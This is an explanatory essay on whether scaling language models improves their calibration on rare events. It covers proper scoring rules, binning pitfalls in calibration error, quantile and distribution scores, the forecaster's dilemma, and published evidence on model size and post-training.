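# Does scaling make language models better or worse calibrated on rare events?

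## What it means to be calibrated on rare events

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also estimate the probability of future events. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to each of 500 events (a bank failing this year, a river topping its levee, a regulator halting a drug trial) and 30 of them happen. If the model were calibrated, we would expect about 10. Its probabilities were too low by a factor of three, and an insurer who used them to price policies would have collected about a third of the money needed to pay claims.

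A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because an event with a true 2% chance sometimes happens. Calibration has to be measured over many forecasts, especially for rare events. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to each of 500 independent events, and 30 of them happen, a rate of 6%. If 2% were right, the chance of 30 or more happening would be less than one in a million. If 3 of 50 events happened, the rate would also be 6%, but the chance of at least that many would be about 8%. A few dozen low-probability questions therefore cannot reliably distinguish a calibrated model from one whose probabilities are off by a factor of three. Events that share causes provide even weaker evidence, since 30 defaults among 500 mortgages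 in one city may all stem from one piece of bad luck.

Low-probability forecasts also need a separate check, because a model whose 2% forecasts are too low and whose 40% forecasts are too high can look well calibrated on average.

A calibrated forecast is not always useful. Suppose 200 of 10,000 small-business loans default within a year. The base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant class of cases, is then 2%. A model that outputs 2% for every loan is perfectly calibrated but does not help a lender decide which loans to refuse. Suppose a second model gives 11% to 1,000 of the loans, of which 110 default, and 1% to the other 9,000, of which 90 default. This model is also calibrated, and it separates riskier loans from safer ones. Unlike the first model, it has sharpness, which is how far forecasts depart from the base rate. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain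 forecasts, measures sharpness as the standard deviation of the forecast probabilities and divides it by the standard deviation of the outcomes. On that ratio, the first model scores 0 and the second about 0.2. A model that gave 100% to every loan that defaults and 0% to the rest would score 1.

The same point holds for quantities. In each round of a simulation, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, drew a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ each time. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2, and gives it as the forecast every time. Over 10,000 rounds, both pass the standard check of calibration, but they give different probabilities for a rare event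 such as an outcome above 3. The climatological forecaster always gives it 1.7%, while the ideal forecaster gives it 16% when μ is 2 and 0.003% when μ is −1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

### Two kinds of rarity

A rare event can be a yes-or-no outcome with a low base rate, such as a loan default, or an extreme value of a quantity, such as a measles season with ten times the usual number of cases. A forecast of a quantity is a distribution, which forecasters often summarise by its quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten, and coverage is the share of outcomes that do. If a quarter of outcomes land above a model's 90% quantiles, coverage is 75% and the upper tail (the high, unlikely end of the distribution) is too low. If no outcomes land above them over many forecasts, the upper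 tail is too high, which is also a calibration failure.

Any threshold turns a quantity into a yes-or-no event, so we can ask about the same situation in both forms. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, did this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. They had AI players start a game, froze it partway, and gave language models a written report on the state of the game world. One question might be whether the Romans' treasury will be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, and the paired question would be how large it will be at turn 180.

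A model can do well on the first form and badly on the second because a yes-or-no answer uses the distribution at only one point. Two models may both give 2% to "more than 1,000 cases", while one concentrates that 2% just above 1,000 and the other spreads it out to 50,000. Both get the same score on the yes-or-no question. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argued that skill at forecasting whether something happens need not carry over to situations where its size matters, and that how much the two differ depends on the shape of the tail.

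A forecaster can be exactly right that an outcome has a 2% chance of exceeding some threshold and still misjudge the average outcome beyond it by a factor of almost four, through a modest error about the shape of the tail. On a bell curve, the threshold with 2% of outcomes above it lies 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and the outcomes beyond it average 2.42, which is only 18% further out. Many quantities have fatter tails. If the chance of exceeding a high value x falls in proportion to x to the power −1.5, the outcomes beyond any high threshold average three times the threshold. With a power of −1.1, they average eleven times the threshold.

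Forecasts of quantities can also be calibrated overall but unreliable for rare events. The standard check sorts outcomes by where they fall in the forecast distribution and tests whether they are spread evenly. If the check uses ten bins, everything above the 90% quantile falls into the last one, and that bin can contain the right number of outcomes even when the forecast badly misjudges how they are spread within it. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports that statistical corrections to European rain forecasts made them calibrated by the ordinary standard, but they remained unreliable for extreme rainfall.

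Coverage also does not measure how far off a quantile is. A 90% quantile that is ten times too high and one that is a thousand times too high may both have 100% coverage. The scoring rule determines whether an evaluation reflects this difference.

### Reading a probability from a language model

Language models produce text, and researchers have several ways of getting a probability out of them.

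The most direct way to get a forecast from a language model is to use its token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. After a question that calls for "Yes" or "No", the probability on "Yes" can serve as the forecast. Some of the probability usually goes to tokens that are not answers, so researchers may rescale the rest to add up to 100%. This method fits poorly with models that reason at length before answering. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token is then not the probability of the model's final answer.

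A second way is to ask the model to write a probability. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, describe this as the typical method in forecasting research, and it works even when the developer gives no access to token probabilities. They also distinguish forecasting from most work on the calibration of language models, which concerns confidence that an answer is correct. A mathematics problem has a settled answer, so all the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and a perfect system would always be 100% confident. But whether a bank fails next year may depend partly on chance, so the best possible forecast could well be 2%. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts of rare events.

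Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, but the count is imprecise for rare events. If each answer has a 2% chance of being "Yes", a run of 100 answers will contain no "Yes" about 13% of the time, and estimating probabilities near one in a thousand takes thousands of answers. A more basic problem is that a model that treats an event as 2% likely can answer "No" every time, since "No" is probably correct, and the count is then zero. Researchers can avoid this second problem by having the model state a probability each time and averaging the results.

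For quantities, researchers usually ask for a set of quantiles. Merrill and colleagues asked for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. A value with a one-in-fifty chance of being exceeded lies above the last of these, where the analyst has to assume the shape of the distribution.

These readings can disagree within one model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call token probabilities and written confidence "not interchangeable", since a model may be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two for identical answers from five open models. The expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) differed between the two readings by 0.30 on average. That difference changed by almost as much when they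 changed the text in front of the answer. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single probability that a model assigns to an event, and a finding about calibration applies to the reading used to measure it.

Developers could settle some of this, but they publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They treat the 2023 GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from outside researchers, who mostly test models as released.

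### Scale, capability and post-training

"Scaling" can refer to several changes that often happen together. Strictly, scale means the size of the model (its number of adjustable parameters) and the amount of data and computation used to train it. A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model. Post-training is all later training, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns from people's preferences between replies. Capability is how well the finished model performs tasks.

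A common yardstick for capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from 41 tests of AI systems, or benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

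σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises from there. Fitting all known scores at once puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, so the quality of a model's probabilities matters only if it affects those scores. Epoch AI also gives each model a single value across its reasoning settings. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 both with step-by-step thinking switched off and with thinking at the maximum, so a study comparing the model's calibration with its capability would use the same capability figure for either mode. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures capability.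 In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

Capability can rise while scale falls. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and gives the model an ECI of 137.6. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about a sixth of that, yet GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have ECI values within half a point of each other, but the estimates of their training compute differ by a factor of about 120 (the figure for Grok 4 is also speculative).

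If GPT-5 gave worse probabilities for rare events than GPT-4.5, the cause could be its smaller scale, its heavier post-training, or something that comes with greater capability, and we couldn't tell which from the comparison. Adding more released models doesn't remove the problem. Merrill and colleagues note that the ECI varies with release date, RLHF, model architecture and each company's practices, so a correlation with the index can't by itself identify a cause.

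When a developer releases several versions of one model, researchers can change one factor and hold the others constant. Meta's Llama-3.1 comes in sizes of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each as a base model and as an "instruct" model that has gone through post-training. Comparing the two base models shows the effect of scale, while comparing the base and instruct models at one size shows the combined effect of RLHF and the other post-training steps.

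The question "Does scaling improve calibration on rare events?" can be answered only if it specifies the kind of rarity, how the probability is read from the model, the score, and the change to the model. One version is whether growing a base model from 70 to 405 billion parameters brings its token probabilities for events with a base rate under 5% closer to the observed frequencies, as measured by expected calibration error. Another is whether released models with a higher ECI state better 90% quantiles for next month's measles cases, as measured by pinball loss, which scores a single quantile. These two versions could have different answers.

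## How scoring rules treat rare events

Researchers compare forecasters by scoring each forecast against the outcome and averaging the scores over many questions. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For an event with a true chance of 1%, the expected error is 0.01(1 − p) + 0.99p = 0.01 + 0.98p, which is lowest at p = 0. A model trained on this score would learn to assign a probability of 0 to every unlikely event.

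Earthquake researchers have ranked real models with a score that has a similar fault. In the "parimutuel gambling score", forecasters in effect bet against each other, so each one's score depends on the others' forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that the score is improper whenever three or more forecasters compete. It is proper with two, but researchers can still misuse it by scoring every model against one fixed reference. If the reference gives 0.4% to an earthquake with a true chance of 0.1%, a forecast of 0% gets the best expected score, higher than the correct forecast of 0.1%.

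### Brier and log scores at small probabilities

The two most common proper scores for yes-or-no questions are

Brier score = (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better for both. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score.) Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score above zero, because the outcome is uncertain. What matters is the excess, the amount that a wrong forecast adds on average. If the true chance is r, the excess is

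Brier: (p − r)²

log: r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

For an event with a true chance of 1%, this gives:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% to an event whose true probability is 1%. This tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, but raises the expected log score by 25%. In a test that also includes uncertain questions, much larger Brier penalties on those questions can easily outweigh the penalty for this error. Making the same error on 120 questions would add less to the total expected Brier score than giving 60% to heads on a single fair coin toss.

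The Brier score depends on absolute differences, so saying 5% when the true chance is 1% adds as much to the expected penalty as saying 45% when it is 41%. As Serafini and colleagues point out, this also means that for any true chance below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to abandon the score. If an event happens one time in a thousand, a forecast of 1 in 400 seems a decent attempt and a forecast of zero seems a failure, yet the zero gets the better expected score. Jewson recommends scores based on the likelihood, such as the log score.

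Jewson acknowledges that the argument appeals to intuition, and a better way to choose a score is to ask what the forecasts are for. Suppose a town can pay for flood protection that costs a fraction c of the damage it would prevent. It should pay if the chance of a flood is above c. If the true chance is 1% and the town believes 0.1%, it makes the wrong choice only when c lies between those two numbers. Averaging the resulting losses equally over all values of c from 0 to 1 gives (p − r)²/2, where p is the true chance and r is the believed one. This is half the excess Brier score. The excess log score averages the same losses but weights each value of c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which gives much more weight to decisions that depend on very small probabilities. The Brier score therefore suits a forecaster whose users act at a wide range of thresholds, while an insurer or a safety regulator, who has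 to act on chances of 1% or less, needs the log score or something like it. Serafini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for earthquake alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

The two scores also differ on errors of equal size in opposite directions. If the true chance is 2%, forecasts of 1% and 3% have the same excess Brier score, but the excess log score is twice as high for the 1% forecast. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the less confident of any two such forecasts gets the better log score.

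The main practical difficulty with the log score is the infinite penalty shown in the table. If an event happens after a model gave it a 0% chance, the model's average penalty becomes infinite, however good its other forecasts were. A common fix is a floor, so that the score never uses a probability below, say, 0.1%. But *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the log score with a floor is no longer proper. With a floor of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0% risks a penalty of at most 6.9, and for any event with a true chance below about 0.27%, saying 0% gives a lower expected penalty than reporting the true chance. The floor therefore rewards forecasters for rounding down to zero on the rare events where the log score was supposed to help. It is better to require forecasts above some minimum and to report that minimum.

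Training can also distort a proper score. Ye and colleagues trained a language model to forecast real events with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from how each answer scored relative to the others. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. They proved that, in large groups, this changes which probability the training pushes the model toward, unless the scores vary by the same amount under every outcome. For rare events, they don't. If a model's answers cluster around 1%, their Brier scores are almost identical when the event doesn't happen and about a hundred times more spread out when it does, so the division shrinks the training update from the rare case. By their formula, a model that correctly says about 1% would be pushed toward about 0.01%. In their experiments,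 the division made probability scores worse but hardly affected how often the model's top answer was right.

### How many questions a test needs

Excess scores are long-run averages, but real tests are short. If every event has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none happens in a test of 100 independent questions, and the forecaster who always says 0.1% then beats the one who always says 1% on both scores. With 500 questions, the 0.1% forecaster still wins about 12% of the time on the Brier score and 4% on the log score. The log score does better because it favours the 1% forecaster once more than 0.39% of the events have happened, while the Brier score requires more than 0.55%.

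Smaller errors take more resolved questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 1% from a true rate of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, we need roughly 1,000 questions. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes roughly 10,000. The test set that Dai and colleagues used to evaluate language-model forecasts has 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, and they cover the whole range of probabilities.

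A model's probabilities for rare events can be much too low even if none of the events happens. When none of n events happens, the data rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a model gave 0.1% to each of 300 events and none happened, the true rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be almost ten times the model's estimate.

*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates models that predict entries in tables of data, warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists. Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' scores and declaring no winner if the interval includes zero. Any such comparison should also report how many events happened, since 1,000 questions with four events contain little information about which small probability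 was right.

### Calibration error and its bins

Many papers on language models report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and take

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of events in bin b that happened|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. With ten equal bins, everything from 0% to 10% falls into the first one. Suppose a model gives 0.1% to 1,000 events and 9% to another 1,000. Of the first group 90 happen, and of the second group only one. The model has the risks exactly backwards. But its average forecast in the bin is 4.55%, and 91 of the 2,000 events happened, which is also 4.55%. Its ECE is zero.

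Narrower bins at the low end would expose this error. For rare events, it makes sense to space the bin edges by ratios (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%) and to report the ratio of observed to expected events in each bin, since a tenfold underestimate of a 1% risk adds only 0.009 to the ECE. But narrower bins hold fewer forecasts, so chance alone produces an error. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a 1% probability to each of 100 events, its measured ECE will average 0.007, because the observed share can only be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. A model that assigns 0.1% to the same events will average just under 0.010, which is hard to distinguish from the calibrated model's result.

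The ECE is also not a proper score. As the loan example showed, a forecaster who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases. The ECE is therefore useful as a diagnostic alongside a proper score, but it is a poor way to choose between models.

Dai and colleagues also report accuracy and AUC, two common measures that can't detect when a small probability is wrong. Accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it is on the right side of 50%, so a model that predicts "no" for every event scores 99% when the base rate is 1%. AUC measures how well a model ranks events that happened above events that didn't. Dividing every probability by ten doesn't change the AUC, and neither does any correction that preserves the order of the forecasts, such as Platt scaling.

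### Scoring quantiles and whole distributions

For quantities, the score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If a forecaster states q as the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile) and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

The scoring rule for a 90% quantile forecast gives a penalty of 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. These unequal penalties make the 90% quantile the forecast with the lowest expected penalty.

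Suppose a disease causes 100 cases in a normal season and 5,000 in a severe one, and one season in ten is severe. One forecaster puts the 90% quantile at 150 and another puts it at 5,000. The first forecaster's quantile loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 in a normal season and 0.9 × 4,850 = 4,365 in a severe one. The second's is 490 in a normal season and zero in a severe one. Both have an expected loss of 441. The higher quantile has a lower expected loss only if the chance of a severe season is above 10%. At 5%, the expected losses are 223 for the low quantile and about 466 for the high one, and at 20% they are 877 and 392.

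A forecaster who raises the 90% quantile to cover a severe season with a 5% chance is making an error, even though the danger is real. That danger should be expressed in a higher quantile, such as the 99% one, which many evaluations leave out. A short test can also favour the wrong forecaster. If severe seasons have a 20% chance, the 90% quantile should be high enough to include them, but a test of ten seasons will contain no severe one about 11% of the time, and a forecaster who gave a low quantile will then score much better.

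Unlike coverage, the pinball loss reflects how far off a quantile is. If the outcome is 100, the loss is 90 for a predicted 90% quantile of 1,000 and 9,990 for one of 100,000. A few quantiles that are far too high can therefore dominate a model's average loss.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes of z or less. Then

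CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is z or less and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores across all thresholds, so it depends on how far a forecast is from the outcome. Suppose two models each give a 90% chance to 100 cases, but the first puts the remaining 10% on 1,000 cases and the second puts it on 100,000. If the outcome is 100, both get the same Brier score on "Will there be more than 500 cases?", but the CRPS is 9 for the first and 999 for the second. The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. Merrill and colleagues found that the relationship between capability and accuracy had opposite signs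 under the two scores, even though the model outputs were the same.

The CRPS is made of Brier scores, so it too gives only a small penalty for missing rare events. Suppose there is a 99% chance of 100 cases and a 1% chance of 5,000. A perfect forecaster has an expected CRPS of 48.5, and one who leaves out the 5,000-case outcome has 49.0. A forecaster who gives that outcome a 5% chance has 56.4. The penalty for overstating the tail by four percentage points is sixteen times the penalty for ignoring it.

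The log score also extends to quantities, as minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome. It heavily penalises a forecaster who gave almost no density to the outcome, wherever it fell. But it needs a complete density, and language models usually supply only a few quantiles. To compute the CRPS, Merrill and colleagues drew straight lines between each forecast's five quantiles, the highest of which was the 90% quantile. A study of one-in-a-hundred outcomes should ask for the 99% quantile directly, and it needs as many cases as a study of 1% events.

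### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court later convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015. Serafini and colleagues put the estimated chance of a large earthquake in the area during the days before at around 0.1%. That estimate may have been correct, but any forecast that low looks bad once the event has happened.

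Testing forecasts of extremes only on the extremes that occurred rewards people who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew a mean μ from a bell curve and then an outcome from a bell curve around μ, so that outcomes overall had mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect forecaster knew μ and gave the correct distribution. An "extremist" gave the same distribution shifted upward by 2.5, a very large bias. Over all rounds, the perfect forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On only the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster had 0.96 and the extremist 0.79. The ranking by log score reversed in the same way.

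Selecting cases by outcome makes even perfect forecasts look too low. In this simulation, most of the variation is random, so an extreme outcome usually combines a somewhat high μ with a large random deviation. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecaster's mean is only 1 on average. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even sorting the pairs of forecasts and outcomes by outcome biases the evaluation. Lerch and colleagues explain that if the evaluation multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of being the true density g(y). If only outcomes above a threshold count, the best forecast puts all its probability above that threshold.

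The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts of the current quarter, a model that allowed volatility to change over time had a CRPS of 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler one. When only the weakest tenth or so of quarters were scored, the simpler model did slightly better on the CRPS and much better on the log score. For inflation, the same kind of selection made all four models seem better at forecasting a year ahead than the current quarter, which is implausible.

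Researchers can test calibration fairly by grouping events by forecast, because the forecasts were fixed before the outcomes. For example, they can take every event to which a model gave less than 5% and count how many happened. They should also choose the cases in a test set by what was known at the time of the forecast. A set of epidemics chosen because they later collapsed would reward forecasters who never expect growth to continue, just as a set of disasters rewards pessimists.

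To put more emphasis on extremes without this bias, researchers can weight thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

with w(z) equal to 1 above some high value and 0 below it. Every case counts, including the many in which nothing extreme happened, and the score remains proper. In the simulation it put the perfect forecaster back in front, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist.

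Weighted scores can be misleading in small samples. If no outcome in the test exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the least probability to exceeding it gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a forecast whose tail was too light with one closer to the truth. As they raised the threshold, the lighter-tailed forecast got the better weighted CRPS more often. In their simulations, weighted scores were no more reliable overall than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. A weighted score can show where two models differ, but it doesn't make up for a lack of extreme outcomes.

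### Limits on what scores can establish about tails

Some properties of a tail remain out of reach even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved this for every proper score, given mild technical conditions. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. Mix them to get M = λF + (1 − λ)G, where λ is a small number. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when B is true. Because M is a mixture, S(M, M) = λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G). Because the score is proper, S(M, M) is no higher than S(G, M), and S(M, F) is no lower than S(F, F). Putting these together gives

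S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F))

The left side is the penalty for forecasting M instead of the truth. The right side goes to zero as λ shrinks, so the penalty can be as small as we like. But M has the heavy tail of F however small λ is.

For example, let G be a bell curve with variance 1, and let F be a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−1.1. If λ is one in a million, M gives about 140 times as much probability as G to outcomes more than six standard deviations out, and the ratio grows without limit further out. The excess CRPS is around a trillionth, which is too small for any realistic test to detect.

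It doesn't help to ask a model how fast its predicted tail falls off or what the highest possible value of a quantity is, because Brehmer and Strokorb also proved that no score makes the true answer to either question the unique best one.

A good average score can't prove that a model has the right kind of tail, but this matters less in practice than it might seem, because few decisions depend on the limiting shape of a tail. The pinball loss is a proper score for a high quantile. The average outcome beyond that quantile, which banks call expected shortfall, also has a proper score if the forecaster states the quantile along with it. An evaluation can therefore score a model's forecasts of both the 99% quantile of losses and the average loss beyond it.

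Taleb's objection to relying on yes-or-no forecasts is strongest where an event's probability and its payoff move in opposite directions. One example uses a skewed (lognormal) quantity with a fixed mean. As its uncertainty parameter rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 40% to 16%, but the share of the mean that comes from those high outcomes rises from 60% to 84%. Venture capitalists face roughly this situation, since their riskier projects fail more often and pay more when they succeed. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on whether such projects succeed and be no help in deciding which to fund.

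For a quantity that can't be negative, the average equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, added up over all thresholds, so a forecaster who is right at every threshold is also right about the average payoff. Taleb's further claim that calibration in probability is meaningless for most businesses is therefore too strong, and he accepts that some outcomes, such as whether a patient survives, are yes-or-no. His objection does hold for evaluations that use a single threshold, and it applies partly to the CRPS. In the example with a 1% chance of 5,000 cases, leaving out the severe outcome raised the CRPS by only 1% but lowered the expected number of cases from 149 to 100.

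Scoring forecasters by the money their users would make or lose avoids this mismatch, but the results are much noisier. The Brier score of one forecast never exceeds 1, so the average score stabilizes fairly quickly even when the underlying quantity has a fat tail. A running total of profits and losses has the same fat tail as the quantity, and Taleb notes that it needs a considerably larger sample. If flood insurance forecasts were scored this way, the result could still depend mostly on one flood after decades of testing.

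## What larger-scale text training does to small probabilities

A base model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its training loss is the log score. Because the log score is proper, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving each token the probability with which it follows that kind of text. The losses on a passage's tokens add up to the log score for the whole passage, so training also rewards good probabilities for complete answers.

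*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to some questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its loss would fall if it followed a simple rule of moving some probability from the favoured answer to the others whenever its confidence is 70%. The paper proves that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind would lower its loss. It then assumes, with only partial proofs, that training finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

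For rare outcomes, the improvement is tiny. Correcting the 70% in the example to 60% saves 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of the log score when it uses natural logarithms). A model that gives 0.2% to an outcome that happens 0.1% of the time loses only

0.001 ln(0.001/0.002) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.998) ≈ 0.0003 nats

per prediction. That is about seventy times less, even though the probability is off by a factor of two. The evidence is also thin, since the training text may describe a particular kind of rare event far fewer times than the roughly 10,000 cases needed to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. A model can make up for some of this by pooling similar kinds of event, and larger models may be better at it.

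Training should therefore correct small probabilities late, after the larger errors on common outcomes. This is a reason to expect scale to help with rare events eventually. It also means that a model can predict text extremely well while its probabilities for rare events are still wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Calibration and model size

The best-known early evidence that scale improves calibration comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and from several other exams. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. Larger models were better calibrated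 in almost all cases, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This is worrying for rare events because a forecaster often has to reserve some probability for outcomes nobody has listed.

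Their headline measure, expected calibration error, also leaves out small probabilities. They computed it from only the most likely answer to each question, which always has a probability of at least 25% when there are four options. Their calibration charts do include the unlikely answers. On true-or-false versions of the BIG-Bench questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident, so statements to which it gave a very low probability were true more often than it predicted. But half of the statements in this test were true, so the result is weak evidence about events with a base rate of 1%.

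Another experiment in the same paper shows that a model's size can change the base rate of the event it is predicting. Models estimated the probability that their own answers were correct. On programming problems, the Brier score of these estimates did not improve with size, because the smallest models almost never wrote a working program and could get a good score by predicting that every answer was wrong.

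Conversely, calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models' median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and test, and hardly changed with size. The calibration error fell because the larger models got more answers right. A model that always gives 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.40 if it is right half the time, and 0.05 if it is right 85% of the time. Forecasts of events can't improve this way, because a model's size doesn't affect how often events such as floods happen. A falling calibration error on exam questions may therefore be no evidence that forecasts are better calibrated.

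Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over meanings instead of tokens. They asked every model two sets of open-ended mathematics questions and two sets of factual ones, and drew 50 answers to each question. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The study included more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, but many post-trained versions were not. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish training details.

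This does not contradict the 2022 result, because the two studies measure the probability differently. Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier work found that larger models had better-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Small models may handle lettered options badly, in which case part of the improvement came from learning the format.

Neither study settles what happens at probabilities of 1% or below. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the confidence in the most common answer, and 50 samples would be too few to test the confidence in the less common ones.

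### Items that appear only once

The training text contains many rare items once or not at all. The Good-Turing method estimates the total probability of the items that don't appear. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 insects, and 60 of them belong to species that she caught only once. The method estimates a 60/1,000, or 6%, chance that the next insect belongs to a new species. The reasoning is that if she set aside one of the 1,000 insects at random, there would be a 6% chance that its species was missing from the other 999. The estimate doesn't specify how to divide the 6% among the unseen species.

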